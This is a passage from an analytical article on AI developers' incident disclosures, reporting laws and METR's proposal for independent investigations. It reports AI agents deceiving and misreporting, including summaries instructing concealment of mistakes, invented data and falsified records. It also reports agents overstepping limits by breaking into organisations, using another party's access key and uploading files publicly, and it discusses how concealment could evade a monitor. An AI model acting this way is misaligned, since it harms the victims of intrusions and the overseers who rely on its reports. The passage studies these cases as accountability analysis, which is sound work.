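By then OpenAI had written its own reporting rules after a different dispute. In early September Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring, and that company officials had known and kept quiet. According to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*, OpenAI answered that the episode wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. OpenAI also denied to Gizmodo that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation.

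On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Any employee can flag a suspected case, and safety and alignment staff decide what happens next. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company aims to publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Larger investigations have a third, longer track, but the article doesn't give its length.

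The third track generally applies to complex cases involving third parties. OpenAI said the Hugging Face intrusion would have been on this track, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The Medicare case probably would have been too. If OpenAI had found the Medicare intrusion on Monday 17 August and called it a minor investigation, the target date would have been 2 September. On the slower third track, 10 September may not have been late. The framework therefore sets looser deadlines for cases in which somebody else has been harmed than for those that stay inside the company.

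Publishing the details of a break-in before the victim has repaired the weakness could lead to another, and the victim should have a say in the timing. These reasons for delaying publication don't apply to a private warning to the victim. OpenAI can also publish an initial notice before it finishes investigating, though Fried and Sabin note that security, legal and responsible-disclosure obligations may delay the details.

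An employee who thinks OpenAI should publish a case but is overruled can appeal to senior leaders, though the final decision still rests with people responsible for the company's reputation. The right to appeal is an improvement on the GPT-4o launch, when it was unclear whether a worried tester could formally object.

### Six reports and their dates

OpenAI released six reports with the framework. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* and Mediafax's Romanian news report *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* give enough dates to measure several delays.

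| Case | Happened | Discovered | Days from discovery to publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model added instructions to ignore its developer to its own notes | 18 July 2026 | 9 August 2026 | 38 |
| Models told themselves to hide mistakes | During GPT-5.6 Sol's training | 9 July 2026 | 69 |
| Model used someone else's exposed access key, then made up data | 15 May 2026 | 25 May 2026 | 114 |
| Model uploaded a file so that it could cite it | October 2025 | 25 May 2026 | 114 |

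OpenAI didn't break its targets, because it set them only when it published these reports. But 114 days is about 80 business days, nearly seven times the target of 12. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, the company admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc" and that it had often waited to collect several cases in one report. The file upload also went unnoticed for about seven months. OpenAI discovered it on the same date as the access-key case, which suggests that the company found both in a later review.

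The second case is the most informative. When a task outgrows a model's context window, the model writes a summary and continues from it. Some instances of GPT-5.6 Sol used these summaries to tell themselves to hide things from users. Mediafax describes one agent that, unable to find some historical data, proposed inventing plausible values and admitting this only if the user asked.

OpenAI detected such instructions in 2.15% of the summaries it monitored while training GPT-5.6 Sol, and in 0.27% while training its successor, GPT-6 Astra. These figures are closer to a postmortem's impact section than anything OpenAI published about the sycophantic update. Unlike a single anecdote, they also let readers consider whether the problem is getting better.

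The improvement may be smaller than it looks. A monitor counts only the concealment it detects, so a model that learned subtler wording would score better without concealing less. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI found Astra's chain of thought much less revealing about potential misbehaviour than before. If Astra's summaries are also harder to interpret, some of the eightfold drop could come from missed cases. OpenAI could test this by planting known examples of concealment in Astra's summaries and counting how many the monitor catches.

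Another report reads more like an ordinary postmortem because it gives a cause and a fix. Agents building a spreadsheet together couldn't open one another's local files, so one uploaded the workbook to a public website where the others could download it. OpenAI traced this partly to a badly configured file system, which it repaired, and it later switched off live internet access during training. OpenAI could offer no such cause for the model that wrote instructions to ignore its developer, and said it saw no obvious reward that would explain the behaviour.

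The Medicare intrusion isn't among the six, although OpenAI had known about it for a month and had emailed Australia six days earlier. The company said the reports weren't comprehensive and didn't reflect the full range or severity of the incidents the framework covers. A reader on 16 September could still have thought the latest problems were only a few invented figures and misplaced files.

### Anthropic's disclosures

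On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's first statement about Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations. The intrusions resulted from misconfigured evaluations, which Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* dates back to April. Code from one model had run on 15 systems.

A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic wrote that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. This August post added the company's response to the July disclosure of what had happened and to how many organisations. Publishing in two stages seems sensible, since people affected by an intrusion need to hear about it before the developer has decided on remedies. Halting the tests was also a stronger response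 than promising to improve them, because it disrupted the company's work and took effect straight away.

Readers can mistake a first disclosure for a complete count. Reuters reported on 9 September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth hacking incident. At the Sydney hearing, Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, said the company had searched "hundreds of millions of transcripts" and found no intrusion into Australian government websites. That is reassuring about Australia, but only to a limited extent, because the company did the search itself.

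A later case involved no break-in. In July an Anthropic model under automated testing sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia website, where it landed in the spam filter. AI Central reports that the city sharply criticised a two-month gap before Anthropic told the police on 7 October. The newsletter also reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, nine days before telling the police. As in the Medicare case, most of the delay came before anyone noticed the incident.

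### What the law requires

Three laws deal specifically with serious incidents at the largest AI developers. The table shows them as they stand in December 2026.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Trigger | "Critical safety incident", usually involving death or injury | Much the same as California's | "Serious incident", which in the code includes serious cybersecurity breaches |
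| Deadline | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days from awareness, depending on the harm |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority such as the police | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
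| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records requests | Exempt from public records requests | Officials must protect confidential information |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

California's definition has four parts. One covers deaths or injuries caused by stealing or tampering with a model's *weights* (the numbers that store what it has learned). Another covers deaths or injuries caused by loss of control of a model. A third covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The fourth applies, even if no one is hurt, when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, unless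 this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines. The deadline for a first report is two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. OpenAI has signed the code. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points this out in response to the company's claim that no clear standard existed for reporting misalignment.

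The Next Web is right that OpenAI had accepted a standard for harmful incidents. The claim is fairer for a case like the wiki, where agents misbehaved but may not have caused a serious breach. It is also unclear whether the code covers a model like the one in the Medicare case. The Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, though the code's signatories agree to track incidents throughout a model's life. California's law has no such exception for a model kept inside the company.

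### One incident under three laws

Suppose a developer is testing an agent internally, and the agent breaks into the network of a Belgian water company. The agent runs on a model already on sale in Europe. It copies maintenance records that contain no personal data. The developer finds out on 1 December 2026. The table adds facts to this case one at a time.

| What the developer discovers | California | New York | EU code |
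|---|---|---|---|
| The agent copied the records | No report | No report | Report by 6 December, if the breach is serious |
| It also falsified its logs to get past the developer's monitoring | Perhaps a report by 16 December | No report yet; from January, perhaps within 72 hours | As above |
| It also shut a valve and injured a worker | Report by 16 December | No report yet; from January, within 72 hours | Report by 6 December |

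The American laws don't require the developer to report the first version of the break-in. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, likewise told Fortune after the wiki story that the transparency laws passed in the US so far wouldn't cover such events. In the second version, the developer has to judge whether the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, and its lawyers could argue either way. The Hugging Face intrusion, in which some agents falsified records, raises much the same question.

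None of the three laws sets a deadline for telling the water company. Reports go to government offices, which may or may not pass them on. Ordinary breach laws don't require notifying the water company either, because the records contained no personal data. According to The Straits Times, Albanese said he was deeply disappointed that OpenAI had taken so long to alert his government. An Australian law modelled on California's would not have made OpenAI act sooner.

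The public might not learn anything either. California's emergency office will publish anonymised totals once a year, starting in 2027. These could show whether incidents are increasing, but people will learn little from them if only a few incidents qualify each year.

### How thresholds choose what the public sees

OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents by the time of the Sydney hearing, according to ACS. It was spending more than $500,000 a day to have AI models search about 50 petabytes of records for other incidents. Axios reported on 26 September that tens of thousands of incidents were under investigation. Many of these may turn out to be harmless, or to be traces of the same event.

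When a company investigates tens of thousands of incidents, a small change in its reporting threshold makes a large difference to how many it publishes. If it investigated 30,000 incidents and reported one in 100, the public would see 300 reports, but at one in 5,000 it would see six. Either threshold could be defensible, but an outsider who sees six reports can't tell which one the company used.

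OpenAI says it gives priority to new mechanisms, meaningful changes in known behaviour, and findings that challenge assumptions about safety, according to a statement quoted in IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026). This suits researchers, who learn little from repeated examples of the same fault, better than it suits the people affected, for whom an incident matters whether or not it is new. The German wiki incident stayed out of public view partly because the behaviour resembled something OpenAI had already reported. Repeated incidents are also informative, because they show that the company hasn't fixed a fault it has already described.

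Regular counts of flagged, investigated and published cases would solve part of this problem. They would take little work compared with the investigations and would not expose any victims. OpenAI says it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers and regulators, and The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* adds that the company is working on ways to report incidents to the US government. Without such criteria, each company sets its own threshold for reporting and decides which cases meet it. CNA notes that OpenAI acknowledged some incidents, including an intrusion into the RubyGems software repository, only after outsiders had reported them.

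### METR's proposal

METR proposed a more systematic approach in July, shortly after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log all incidents in which AI agents deliberately act against their users' intentions. It wants the worst investigated in depth, with outside researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it closely. In May, METR had published a study documenting 44 such incidents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

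Investigators would first establish what the model did, how its reasoning developed, whether it tried to deceive people and which safeguards were active. They would then look for the cause in training by searching the training data for similar behaviour and, ideally, retraining a model without parts of that data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. OpenAI reported no such retraining experiment after its sycophantic update. Investigators would also check whether the developer's planned remedies addressed the cause.

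This would require much more access than METR and Redwood had in August. Investigators would need to run the models involved, search training data and interview staff. The August team couldn't run the main model. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower early investigations to establish the basic facts.

The proposal has two weaknesses. METR has an interest in it, because METR would be an obvious candidate to investigate, though few other groups have the skills. The more serious weakness is that the proposal's central questions are about the model's motives. A model's training can't explain why on-call staff let a test continue after an alert, or why an email to Canberra took nearly four weeks. An investigator could ask staff about this, but only if the terms of the investigation allow interviews, and METR's terms in August did not. Systematic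 logs of when someone flagged each case and who closed it would also help, because they would record the company's decisions along with the model's.

### The official inquiries

Governments have meanwhile begun their own inquiries. On 30 September an official at the Federal Trade Commission confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI at about the same time, according to AI Central. Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face breach earlier in September, and House Democrats sent questions in October. Australia's government began a forensic investigation with help from its signals intelligence agency and is considering whether the Medicare intrusion broke the law.

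Axios's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* reports that the FTC's inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. That disclosure can't have caused the inquiry, so the timing gives developers no reason to conclude that disclosure attracts investigators. Silence also doesn't protect a company once an inquiry starts, as the conviction of Uber's former security chief showed.

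The inquiries may encourage companies to report incidents promptly but discourage them from explaining incidents fully. They make it riskier to delay reporting an incident. OpenAI told New South Wales within 48 hours as the pressure was building, though Kwon credited its monitoring. But an investigator would want to quote a detailed account of who knew what and why they did nothing, so a cautious company would notify quickly and explain little. A fixed target such as "six business days" also carries the legal risk of any precise public promise.

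Some inquiries give witnesses legal protection. Australian law generally stops courts from using evidence given to a parliamentary committee to establish fault, so Kwon could make admissions more safely at the hearing than in a blog post. The American AI laws offer developers less protection. California exempts incident reports from public records requests, but the attorney general, who sues developers under the law, can obtain them.

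A pilot who reports an inadvertent violation to NASA's aviation reporting system within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the FAA, provided the violation involved no crime or accident. This gives the pilot a reason to report early, even if nobody else has noticed the mistake. California and New York offer developers no comparable reward for reporting an intrusion that the victim might never have discovered.
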